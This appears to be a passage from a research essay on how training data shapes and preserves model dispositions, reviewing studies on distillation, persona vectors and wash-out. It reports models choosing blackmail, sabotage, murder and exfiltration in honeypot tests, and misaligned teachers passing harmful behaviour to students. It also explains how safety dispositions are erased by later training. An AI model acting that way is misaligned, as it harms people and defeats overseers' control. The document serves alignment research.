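The strength of the disposition depended on which one was taught. Training on Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites gave an average animal-welfare score of 1.65 out of 5, compared with 2.03 for GPT-4.1's. (If the 60 coding and factual prompts all scored zero, as they should, the averages on the other 140 were about 2.4 and 2.9.) For self-preservation, the larger Qwen model's rewrites gave 7.6 and the student's own gave 7.7. That difference is well within the noise, since three audits of one model had a standard deviation of about 0.2.

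### Distance or more explicit reasons?

GPT-4.1's rewrites may have worked better because they were further from the student's own output, or because GPT-4.1 is better at following the rewriting instruction. The animal welfare instruction asked for reasons specific to the prompt, practical and not preachy, and a model with 4 billion parameters could easily produce vaguer ones. Starting from the same first response keeps the topic and the recommendation similar, but doesn't guarantee that the rewrites give equally explicit reasons.

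De la Fuente and Conmy also varied the reasons given in the responses while keeping GPT-4.1 as the writer. For each animal-welfare prompt, GPT-4.1 produced a first response, a rewrite with more explicit moral reasons, and a "stripped" version that kept the recommendation but gave only practical reasons. For example, the rewrite recommends moving the spider because there is "a decent chance spiders can have some morally relevant experiences", while the stripped version recommends moving it to avoid mess and cleanup. Students trained on either of the first two versions expressed more concern for animals than students trained on the stripped one. Explicit reasons can therefore strengthen a disposition even when the writer stays the same.

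The result for Qwen3.6-27B is harder to explain this way. A model of that size should be able to follow the instruction, yet its more familiar rewrites produced less concern for animals than GPT-4.1's. Its rewrites may still have contained less moral reasoning. De la Fuente and Conmy call this comparison observational, because changing the rewriter also changes the distance. Researchers could separate the effects of distance and moral reasoning by having a judge score the rewrites for moral reasoning, then training on pairs with equal scores.

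The experiment with boxed answers shows that a stated reason can also make a behaviour more general. After training on boxed maths solutions, Qwen3-4B boxed only 10.3% of its answers to questions outside maths. When every solution began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5%. It was 97.4% when de la Fuente and Conmy also excluded the boxed answers from the loss, so the student learned to box its answers without being trained directly on the tokens in the box. However, a sentence that only described the question as one of a larger set also raised the rate, to 62.5%, and they have no explanation for that.

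### Can a developer remove the surprise and keep the disposition?

De la Fuente and Conmy also worked with a larger student, Qwen3-32B, and about 10,000 responses in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence to all kinds of questions. The philosophy is meant to make a model less self-interested. They tested this in fictional scenarios very unlike the training prompts, where the model could commit murder or move data out without permission (exfiltration).

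| Training data | GPQA | Murder and exfiltration, average rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% to 46% |
| Claude Opus's responses | 48.0% | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| The same, with the most surprising 5% of tokens masked | 63.3% | 4.3% |
| Responses the student wrote itself | 60.6% | 12.1% |

Masking recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy and shrank the reduction of roughly forty points by only about two. The disposition evidently didn't depend much on the most surprising tokens, perhaps because many of them concerned style. Having the student write the responses shrank the reduction by about ten points and recovered slightly less accuracy, so for this student masking was the better way to reduce surprise.

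There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. One apparent gap of 8.3 points between two models shrank to 0.2 when the researchers tested both in the same session, and they didn't test all the models above in one session. Masking also recovered fewer points on GPQA when they trained all the weights (6) than when they used LoRA (15). In a third setup, where they mixed the student's ordinary answers to unrelated prompts into the training data, masking raised the rate of harmful actions from 4.0% to 14.0%.

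### Better reasons from the same model

In Anthropic's experiments on Claude, the writer and the trained model belong to the same model family. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in "honeypots", fictional situations that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail or sabotaging a rival's research. The model took the unethical option 22% of the time.

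They then generated many similar situations, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted, and fine-tuned it on those. The rate fell only to 15%. The earlier calculation about filtered self-outputs may explain the small effect. If the model resisted the training honeypots about as often as the test ones, 78% of its responses would pass the filter. SFT on them would then push up the log-odds of resisting with a force of only 0.22, and the kept responses would lie only 0.25 nats from the model's ordinary distribution.

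The next version used context distillation. The best temporary instruction told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The model refused the bait in both datasets, but it explained the refusal in terms of its values more often when given the instruction. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and the results were similar when every dataset was cut to 8,000 transcripts.

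The more ordinary responses were therefore less effective training data, even though both sets showed the right action. This is evidence against choosing the demonstrations closest to the student's usual output when the aim is to change a disposition. It isn't evidence that distance helps, because Kutasov and colleagues varied the instructions rather than the perplexity, and the instructions changed the reasons as well as the distance.

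Their second dataset suggests that extra distance is not enough. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. Claude answers under an added instruction, then sees the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a statement of principles for its models, and rewrites the answer. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced the rate of unethical actions to about 1%. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, barely below the starting rate, even though those answers also came from a prompt whose instruction was later removed, the technique that had worked so well on the honeypots.

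Kutasov and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the ethical reasoning. The rewrite could also have changed an answer's length, firmness or tone, and the experiment doesn't separate these possible causes. But Claude wrote the text both before and after the rewrite, so a switch to another model's style can't explain the difference.

### The same response under different instructions

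Surprise is easier to isolate if the response stays fixed and only the training prompt changes. Suppose a student gives ethical reasons in 40% of its answers to a plain prompt, in 95% when instructed to give reasons, and in 5% when instructed to pursue its goals at any cost. The table shows how much SFT on an answer with ethical reasons raises the log-odds of giving them.

| Instruction in the training prompt | Probability of giving reasons | Push towards giving reasons |
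|---|---|---|
| Asks for reasons | 95% | 0.05 |
| None | 40% | 0.60 |
| Opposes them | 5% | 0.95 |

Context distillation trains without the instruction because the developer wants the student to learn the behaviour. Inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains with an instruction to prevent the student from learning an unwanted behaviour in the training data, such as cheating on a test. Because the instruction tells the student to cheat, the cheating in the responses is expected, and the student learns less of it as a general habit. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

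One possible explanation is that training changed the student less. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes another, in which the student ties the behaviour to the instruction and so doesn't show it elsewhere. The two explanations predict different results when a user later gives the same instruction. The student's response should hardly change if it merely learned less, but it may have become better at misbehaving on request if it tied the behaviour to the instruction.

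Kutasov and colleagues tried the opposite of inoculation. They placed an instruction to "stop at nothing" to achieve the model's goals before highly aligned responses. This instruction ordinarily makes misaligned behaviour more common, so the aligned responses became more surprising, and training on them reduced misalignment more than training without the instruction. More surprising responses push the model further during training, which would explain the result. But the honeypot tests also press the model to pursue a goal, so the instruction made the training prompts more like the tests, and the student may have learned to resist that kind of pressure specifically.

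The surprise in these examples is about whether the student shows the disposition at all. Average perplexity may barely reflect this surprise, because most of a response's tokens can be equally predictable under every version of the prompt.

### Distance along one trait

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Their projection difference uses such a direction to estimate how far a dataset would push a student towards the trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find the direction, which takes up the first three steps below. For concern for animals, the whole procedure would be:

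1. Write some instructions that ask for concern for animals and others that ask for indifference, and have the student answer the same questions under both.
2. Have a judge model score the answers, and keep only coherent ones that show the intended attitude.
3. At one layer of the network, average the student's activations over the tokens of each kept answer. The mean for concerned answers minus the mean for indifferent ones is the persona vector, v.
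4. For each training prompt, average the activations in the same way over the training response and over the student's own response.
5. Subtract the second average from the first, and measure how far the result points along v:

projection difference = average of [a(training response) − a(student's response)] · v / ‖v‖

Here a stands for the averaged activations and ‖v‖ for the length of v.

Perplexity and projection difference can rank datasets very differently. Unlike perplexity, the projection difference averages zero on the student's own output, as a distance should. If a developer keeps only the one answer in fifty that mentions the spider's suffering, perplexity may not change, but the projection difference should be clearly positive. Answers written in pirate speech with no more concern for animals than usual would have high perplexity and a projection difference near zero. A negative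 projection difference means the data would push the student away from the trait.

The projection difference is meant to predict how training will change a trait, so that developers can first filter out data likely to cause an unwanted change. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, cite the work on persona vectors as evidence that activation shifts towards such a vector can predict changes in behaviour. There is no comparable reason to expect this of perplexity, which gives the same weight to an improbable connective as to an improbable moral judgement. Calculating the projection difference for the GPT-4.1 and Qwen rewrites would help to show whether GPT-4.1's contained more of the trait.

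Projection difference has a weakness: it depends on finding the right direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at many points during the initial training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding an early vector to the finished model's activations induced the trait. Two different directions can therefore both control a trait, and they could give different projection differences for the same dataset. The researchers also found that different ways of eliciting a trait capture different aspects of it. A vector for concern for animals might mainly reflect talk of suffering, and less whether the advice spares the spider.

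### Does a stronger disposition spread further?

A disposition that is stronger in the situations it was taught in will usually also appear more often elsewhere. Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, or to be sycophantic about one subject. They then measured how often the behaviour appeared in other subjects. For each pair of subjects, the two rates followed roughly the same line across models and training settings:

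Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.8 (invented values), a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe cooking advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate were 90%, the cooking rate would be 70%.

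The line explained at least 90% of the variation in all 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison. It was less accurate at predicting models left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Changing the weight decay or the size of the LoRA correction barely affected the slope. Training only the last three layers reduced the slope for unsafe advice but not for sycophancy, which appeared about as often in new subjects as in the trained one.

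Mukherjee and colleagues didn't vary who wrote the training text, so we don't know whether familiar text follows the same line. If it does, less effective demonstrations will look less general because they taught less. A fair test of generality would be to train one student on the less effective set for longer, until both students show the disposition equally often in the trained subject, and then compare them outside it. De la Fuente and Conmy instead gave both students the same number of passes over their training text.

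Kutasov and colleagues come closer to comparing datasets that instil a disposition equally strongly. Training on about 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts reduced unethical actions on their test to about 1%, as did training on 3 million tokens of advice. But the model trained on advice did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The honeypot transcripts closely resembled the test, so a low score after training on them was weaker evidence of a general change. Two datasets written by the same model can evidently instil a disposition equally well by one measure but differ in how far it generalises.

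How far a behaviour spreads also depends on the type of request used in training. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on harmful responses covering three subjects and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). The misbehaviour spread more easily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. If concern for animals spreads in the same way, a student trained only on advice questions should show more of it when advising on other subjects than when writing stories, however familiar the demonstrations are.

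### When the text is familiar but the teacher is not

SFT uses the writer's text both as the context the student reads and as the target it learns to imitate. Askin and colleagues separated these two roles. They made a misaligned teacher by training a model on harmful responses to one kind of request. The student, a copy of the model from before that training, learned from the teacher on ordinary, harmless prompts. In one version, the student trained on the teacher's responses with any harmful ones filtered out. In another, which used on-policy distillation, the student wrote the responses and the teacher only scored them.

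These are the average rates of misaligned responses for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The student began at 6.7% and its teachers averaged 83.3%.

| Training method | Writer of the text | After general prompts | After maths prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full distribution | Teacher | 71.5% | 31.8% |

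The student picked up more of the misbehaviour from its own text than from SFT on the teacher's, so a model can acquire an unfamiliar disposition from familiar text. But familiarity doesn't explain the advantage over SFT, because the strongest transfer came from teacher-written text with the teacher's full probabilities. The subject of the prompts mattered more. Maths examples transmitted less than half as much misbehaviour as general ones, even though there were over six times as many of them.

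Changing the writer also made little difference when the teacher stayed the same. With Qwen3-14B and a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring, 52.8% of the student's responses were misaligned when it trained on the teacher's own text, and 51.7% when the text came from a model misaligned on summarising sports. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where the misbehaviour appears and the data determine how much of it the student picks up.

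This limits any measure based only on the text. In on-policy distillation, the text starts out as the student's own, so its projection difference averages zero and its perplexity is normal for the student, and neither measure would have predicted the change.

### Keeping unwanted dispositions out

A penalty on model shift directly limits how much the student's outputs change, whoever wrote the training text. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested one while training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on school maths problems, which should have no effect on character. They measured "persona drift" by how often the model chose the answer that fitted the trait in questions about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Up to 200,000 training tokens, most changes were within the margin of error. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, plain SFT produced the largest rise. Adding a penalty on KL(trained‖student) left the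 model indistinguishable from the original on this measure for every amount of training data.

It is unclear how the penalty achieved this. Its weight was only 0.001, so if the KL is averaged over tokens like the ordinary loss, a shift of one nat per token would add 0.001 to the loss. The formula in the paper also subtracts the penalty, which would reward the model for moving away, but this is probably a misprint. The penalised models also improved less on the tasks, so some of their stability may come from learning less.

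Models trained with the KL penalty gave stable answers about character, but they weren't safer in every respect. On the maths data, jailbreak prompts succeeded against them 11.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% for models trained with plain SFT, averaged over the amounts of training.

Inoculation prompting reduced persona drift no more than plain SFT did. Vennemeyer and colleagues added requests for bad behaviour, such as logical fallacies, to half of the maths prompts. If the solutions were sound, they contained no bad behaviour for the requests to account for, so the result is weak evidence of how well inoculation works on data that do contain an unwanted trait.

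A KL penalty also restricts changes in disposition whether or not they are wanted. If a student mentions the spider's suffering in 2% of its answers and training raises this to 90%, KL(trained‖student) is at least 3.2 nats per response, however naturally the demonstrations are worded. A penalty strong enough to prevent that shift would also prevent the student from learning the concern for animals.

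## Do dispositions taught with familiar text survive later training?

The evidence that familiar text can cause less forgetting concerns abilities the student had before the training. It doesn't establish that familiar text prevents wash-out, the loss of a newly taught disposition during later training, because a method can protect old abilities without making the new disposition durable.

Familiar demonstrations may change the student only slightly, so that later training easily reverses the change. They may instead build the disposition out of habits the student already has, so that it lasts as long as those habits do. Measuring the perplexity of the demonstrations can't distinguish between these two outcomes.

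### The same text can protect abilities and erase a disposition

The impermanence training described earlier cut Qwen3-32B's rate of murder and exfiltration from at least 40% to under 3%, but it also lowered the student's GPQA score from 70% to 48.0%. To prevent that loss, de la Fuente and Conmy added replay, in this case the student's own answers to 2,956 ordinary prompts unrelated to the philosophy.

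| Use of the replay text | GPQA | Murder and exfiltration, average rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| Mixed in from the start | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Added after the disposition | 71.2% | 41.0% |

Replay restored the student's science score in both cases, but when it came afterwards, the disposition all but disappeared. The result for late replay comes from a separate, earlier run, so the size of the contrast is approximate. (The paper gives that run's murder rate as 35% in one place and 48% in another.)

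This fits the earlier result that replay works as an estimate of a KL penalty towards the student before fine-tuning. That student had the science ability but lacked the disposition, so training on its text alone moves the model back towards having the ability and lacking the disposition. When the two kinds of text are mixed, Claude's responses continue to strengthen the disposition while the replay keeps the rest of the model's behaviour stable.

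De la Fuente and Conmy also replaced the student's own replay answers with answers from Anthropic's Sonnet to the same prompts. The student scored 38.9% on GPQA with Sonnet's answers, compared with 71.7% with its own. The rate of harmful actions was 1.0% with Sonnet's answers and 1.5% with the student's. Familiar replay therefore made a large difference to the old ability but no clear difference to the new disposition. This was a single run with one other writer, and they measured the disposition only at the end of that training.

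### Does later training spare familiar examples?

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, examined how familiarity before SFT relates to forgetting after it. They used the public OLMo-2-7B base model and its public SFT version, which was trained on Tulu 3, a mixture of chat, maths, code, safety and other data. They trained the SFT version further on 52 million tokens of chemistry text and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 of the Tulu examples.

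The chemistry training raised loss more on examples that had higher loss under the base model. The pattern also held within individual sources of the Tulu mixture. Differences in loss under the SFT model could have explained it, so Feng and colleagues compared examples with similar losses under that model. The familiar ones still showed about a quarter as much forgetting as the unfamiliar ones.

However, this comparison doesn't rule out that familiar examples had less to lose. If two examples have the same loss after SFT, the one with the higher loss before SFT must have gained more from it. Suppose chemistry training wipes out half of every gain:

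| Loss (invented figures) | Familiar example | Unfamiliar example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| After SFT | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After chemistry training | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| Rise during chemistry training | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Share of the SFT gain lost | 50% | 50% |

The familiar example shows an eighth as much forgetting, although what SFT taught was equally fragile in both cases. Dividing the rise in loss by the gain from SFT would be a fairer measure. This matters especially for a new disposition, because the demonstrations have to teach something the student seldom does. An example from which the student learns almost nothing will show little wash-out, but it does little to instill the disposition.

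The Tulu examples are also ordinary SFT responses rather than demonstrations of one disposition. Their loss can rise because the model's wording has changed, even if it would still give the same advice. A model could also lose a disposition through changes to a few decisive tokens, with little effect on the average loss.

### Making text familiar by training on it earlier

In other experiments, Feng and colleagues controlled the familiarity themselves. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, and varied how much of a music dataset they included, from none to all of it. They then trained every model on the music data until its loss stopped improving, and finally on 200 million tokens of chemistry text.

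After the music training, all the models had nearly the same loss on music. After the chemistry training, the models whose pretraining included more of the music data had kept more of what they had learned. A test given right after the music training would not have shown this difference, so models that score the same at that point may still differ in how much they keep after later training.

The models with early exposure had also seen more music text in total, so in a second experiment each model saw the music data exactly once, split between pretraining and the later stage. Moving more of it into pretraining raised the loss on music right after the music training but lowered it after the chemistry training. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, though they also report that retention kept improving as the early share grew. They seem to favor an intermediate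 split because they want good results at both points.

They explain the benefit with a simplified network in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights:

strength = w₁ · w₂

The gradients for w₁ and w₂ are each proportional to the other weight, so if both weights are zero, neither can change. Pretraining on web text alone leaves the features specific to music at zero, so later music training has to alter features that other subjects share. Chemistry training then overwrites those shared features. If the pretraining data includes some music, the model develops separate features for it, and chemistry training doesn't change them. Real networks are less rigid because they can learn new features during fine-tuning.

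The benefit was less consistent in larger models. At one billion parameters, early exposure still improved the trade-off between remembering music and learning the next task. It brought no noticeable improvement when the first task was FLAN, an instruction-following dataset, but it did help when the Tulu mixture replaced FLAN.

These experiments are good evidence that a model's history affects how durable its later learning is, but they don't support rewriting demonstrations to make them familiar. Early exposure lowers a text's perplexity because the student has already learned some of the content, whereas rephrasing lowers it by changing only the text. If durability comes from features that the student built during pretraining, rephrasing a demonstration would lower its perplexity without making the learning more durable.

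### Documents before demonstrations

Developers can also prepare a student by training it on documents about the principles behind a disposition before giving it demonstrations. Li and colleagues had released two versions of Qwen3-32B trained on the impermanence philosophy. One had only SFT on Claude's responses, while the other trained on synthetic documents first. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training both on ordinary prompts answered by the original student, and measured how much of the disposition disappeared:

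share lost = (rate after − rate before) / (untrained student's rate − rate before)

The rates are for murder and exfiltration, before and after the continued training. At its worst checkpoint, the version trained with SFT alone had lost 88% of its improvement, and the version trained on documents first had lost 39%. For illustration, if both had started at 10% and the untrained student's rate were 43%, their rates would have risen to 39% and 23%. GPQA scores recovered during the same training, so a developer who monitored only abilities would have thought the training had succeeded.

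Each figure comes from one training run. The gap is too wide to be explained by sampling error in the tests, but another run could give a different result. The document stage also gave that model more training on the philosophy, so the comparison can't show whether the timing, the format or the extra training made the disposition last. In a separate test before any later training, the version with documents already had a lower average rate of harmful actions, at 4.3% against 12.3%. Exfiltration fell from 20.0% to zero, but murder rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

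The disposition also eroded more when later training continued with the same LoRA adapter than when it added a new adapter or trained all the weights at a low learning rate. De la Fuente and Conmy report that mixing student-written text into the original training helped the disposition survive. But the result depended on which ordinary prompts were used for that text, and most of these comparisons had one run each. If the prompts resemble those in the later training, the model may already have learned most of what that training would teach, so the training would disturb the disposition less.

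Every model tested for wash-out had learned its disposition from Claude's text. The experiments therefore don't compare familiar demonstrations with unfamiliar ones, or show whether a disposition taught with the student's own demonstrations would have lasted longer.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents can also last through reinforcement learning. Their documents discussed Anthropic's constitution or told stories about AIs that behave well. A large set, weighted towards stories, reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. To test persistence, they prepared four versions of a model the size of Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The baseline had only SFT on general data. The other three were first trained on constitutional documents, then had SFT on the same general data, on harmless responses, or on answers about the model's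 values.

All four then went through RL in environments that rewarded harmlessness. The versions that began with documents kept their advantage, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that documents and RL together produced a better model. This result is informative because the baseline could have caught up during RL. But the RL had the same goal as the documents, so it didn't test whether training with a different goal would erase their effect. RL on programming or maths problems, with no reward for harmlessness, would be a harder test.

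### Do models revert to their pretraining distribution?

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that documents work by changing what the model expects of AIs in general. They argue that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on expectations from pretraining, including those it learned from science fiction. An older and broader version of this idea is that further fine-tuning tends to return a model to its pretraining distribution, which Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) called elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*.

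Ji and colleagues' theory treats a language model as a program that compresses several datasets at once. Adding a small new dataset worsens the fit to each existing dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches more. However, the theorem concerns a model trained on all the datasets together, while in practice developers fine-tune on one after another. It also depends on the amount of data, so it can't be used to predict how results would differ between demonstrations of equal size but different perplexity.

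In the main test, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were first trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more of the positive or safe examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Because the later data directly taught the opposite behaviour, this result shows how quickly training can reverse a behaviour, rather than whether a disposition fades during unrelated training.

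In another test, they saved checkpoints during SFT and found that training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's outputs gave a lower loss than the reverse. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, the losses were 0.159 and 0.202. They concluded that moving back is easier than moving forward. But as the earlier split of cross-entropy shows, the loss on sampled text includes that text's entropy, so the gap could also be due to the earlier checkpoint's outputs being more predictable.

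Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, extended the idea in two ways. They found that misaligned models also return quickly to their starting behaviour after a little training on benign responses, so reversion doesn't only affect good behaviour. They also offered a reason why some dispositions might revert faster than others. They call the part of the SFT push that comes from the model's own probabilities the "rebound force", and in the simplest case it is

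rebound = −a · N₁ + (1 − a) · N₂

Here a is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. N₁ is the sum of the squared next-token probabilities among its aligned answers, and N₂ is the same sum among its other answers. Each sum is 1 if the next token is always the same and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely. If a is 0.9 and N₂ is 0.1, the rebound is −0.89 when the aligned answers all start with the same token, and −0.08 when their first token is equally likely to be any of ten.

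This force acts only during training, despite its name. If the later training data matched the model's own unselected outputs, the rest of the update would cancel the force exactly, as in the earlier calculation about self-outputs.

To test the prediction, Huang, Chen and Dong made four sets of safe responses that ranged from a fixed template to varied styles. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on each set, then trained the resulting models further on either unsafe responses or the general chat requests in Alpaca. When models started at the same level of safety, those trained on less varied responses lost safety faster, even when the later training was on Alpaca.

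The Alpaca result comes closer to a test of wash-out than the experiments by Ji and colleagues, but Huang, Chen and Dong had already fine-tuned all the models on Alpaca before the safety training, to teach them to follow instructions. Their experiments show that a model adapts faster to data it has seen before, so returning to Alpaca may have revived the models' earlier behaviour more effectively than unfamiliar chat data would have.

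The experiments used datasets that differed in variety, and were not designed to vary perplexity. But selecting for low perplexity also tends to reduce variety. If narrower training data make a disposition easier to erase, then choosing the most familiar demonstrations, or sampling demonstrations at a low temperature, could make it less durable. The experiments did not test this inference.

The familiarity of the later data may also matter. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies elasticity to individual examples and argues that later examples cause the most reversion when they differ most from the aligned model's predictions. This could help explain why training on the original student's answers washed out the impermanence disposition. After training on Claude's responses, the model may have assigned low probability to its own earlier style, so text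 that was once familiar could produce large updates.

### How to test familiarity directly

None of these studies varies the perplexity of demonstrations while keeping their content fixed, and then measures how well the disposition survives. A suitable experiment would have four steps:

1. Have one model write many paraphrases of each demonstration, and have a judge discard any that change the advice or weaken the reasons. From the rest, make one set with low perplexity under the student and one with high perplexity, matched for length and variety.
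2. Train a copy of the student on each set until both show the disposition equally often, in the situations they trained on and in new ones.
3. Continue training both copies on the same unrelated data. Repeat this with text from the original student, text from another model, and RL on maths problems.
4. At regular intervals, measure the share of the disposition that each copy has lost. Give a third copy only the later training, to show what that training does to a student without the disposition.

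Using one writer helps keep the quality of the reasons the same. Matching for variety separates the effect of familiarity from that of the narrowness Huang, Chen and Dong studied.

The two copies need to show the disposition equally strongly before the later training, because percentages can mislead. Suppose one model shows concern for animals in 98% of relevant answers and another in 70%, and later training lowers the log-odds of both by 1.7. The first falls to 90% and the second to 30%. The first disposition looks far more durable, although both fell by the same amount in log-odds.

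The copy trained on familiar demonstrations might need more passes to reach the same strength, and the extra passes could affect durability. A second pair of copies, both trained for the same number of updates, would show how much this matters. The experiment would also need several random seeds to measure how much wash-out varies between runs.

A final stage could retrain the copies that lost the behaviour on a few of the original demonstrations. Huang, Chen and Dong found that models relearned a behaviour faster if they had originally trained on it for longer, even when later training had returned them to about the same starting score. Two copies that no longer mention the spider's suffering might therefore differ in how quickly they relearn to mention it.
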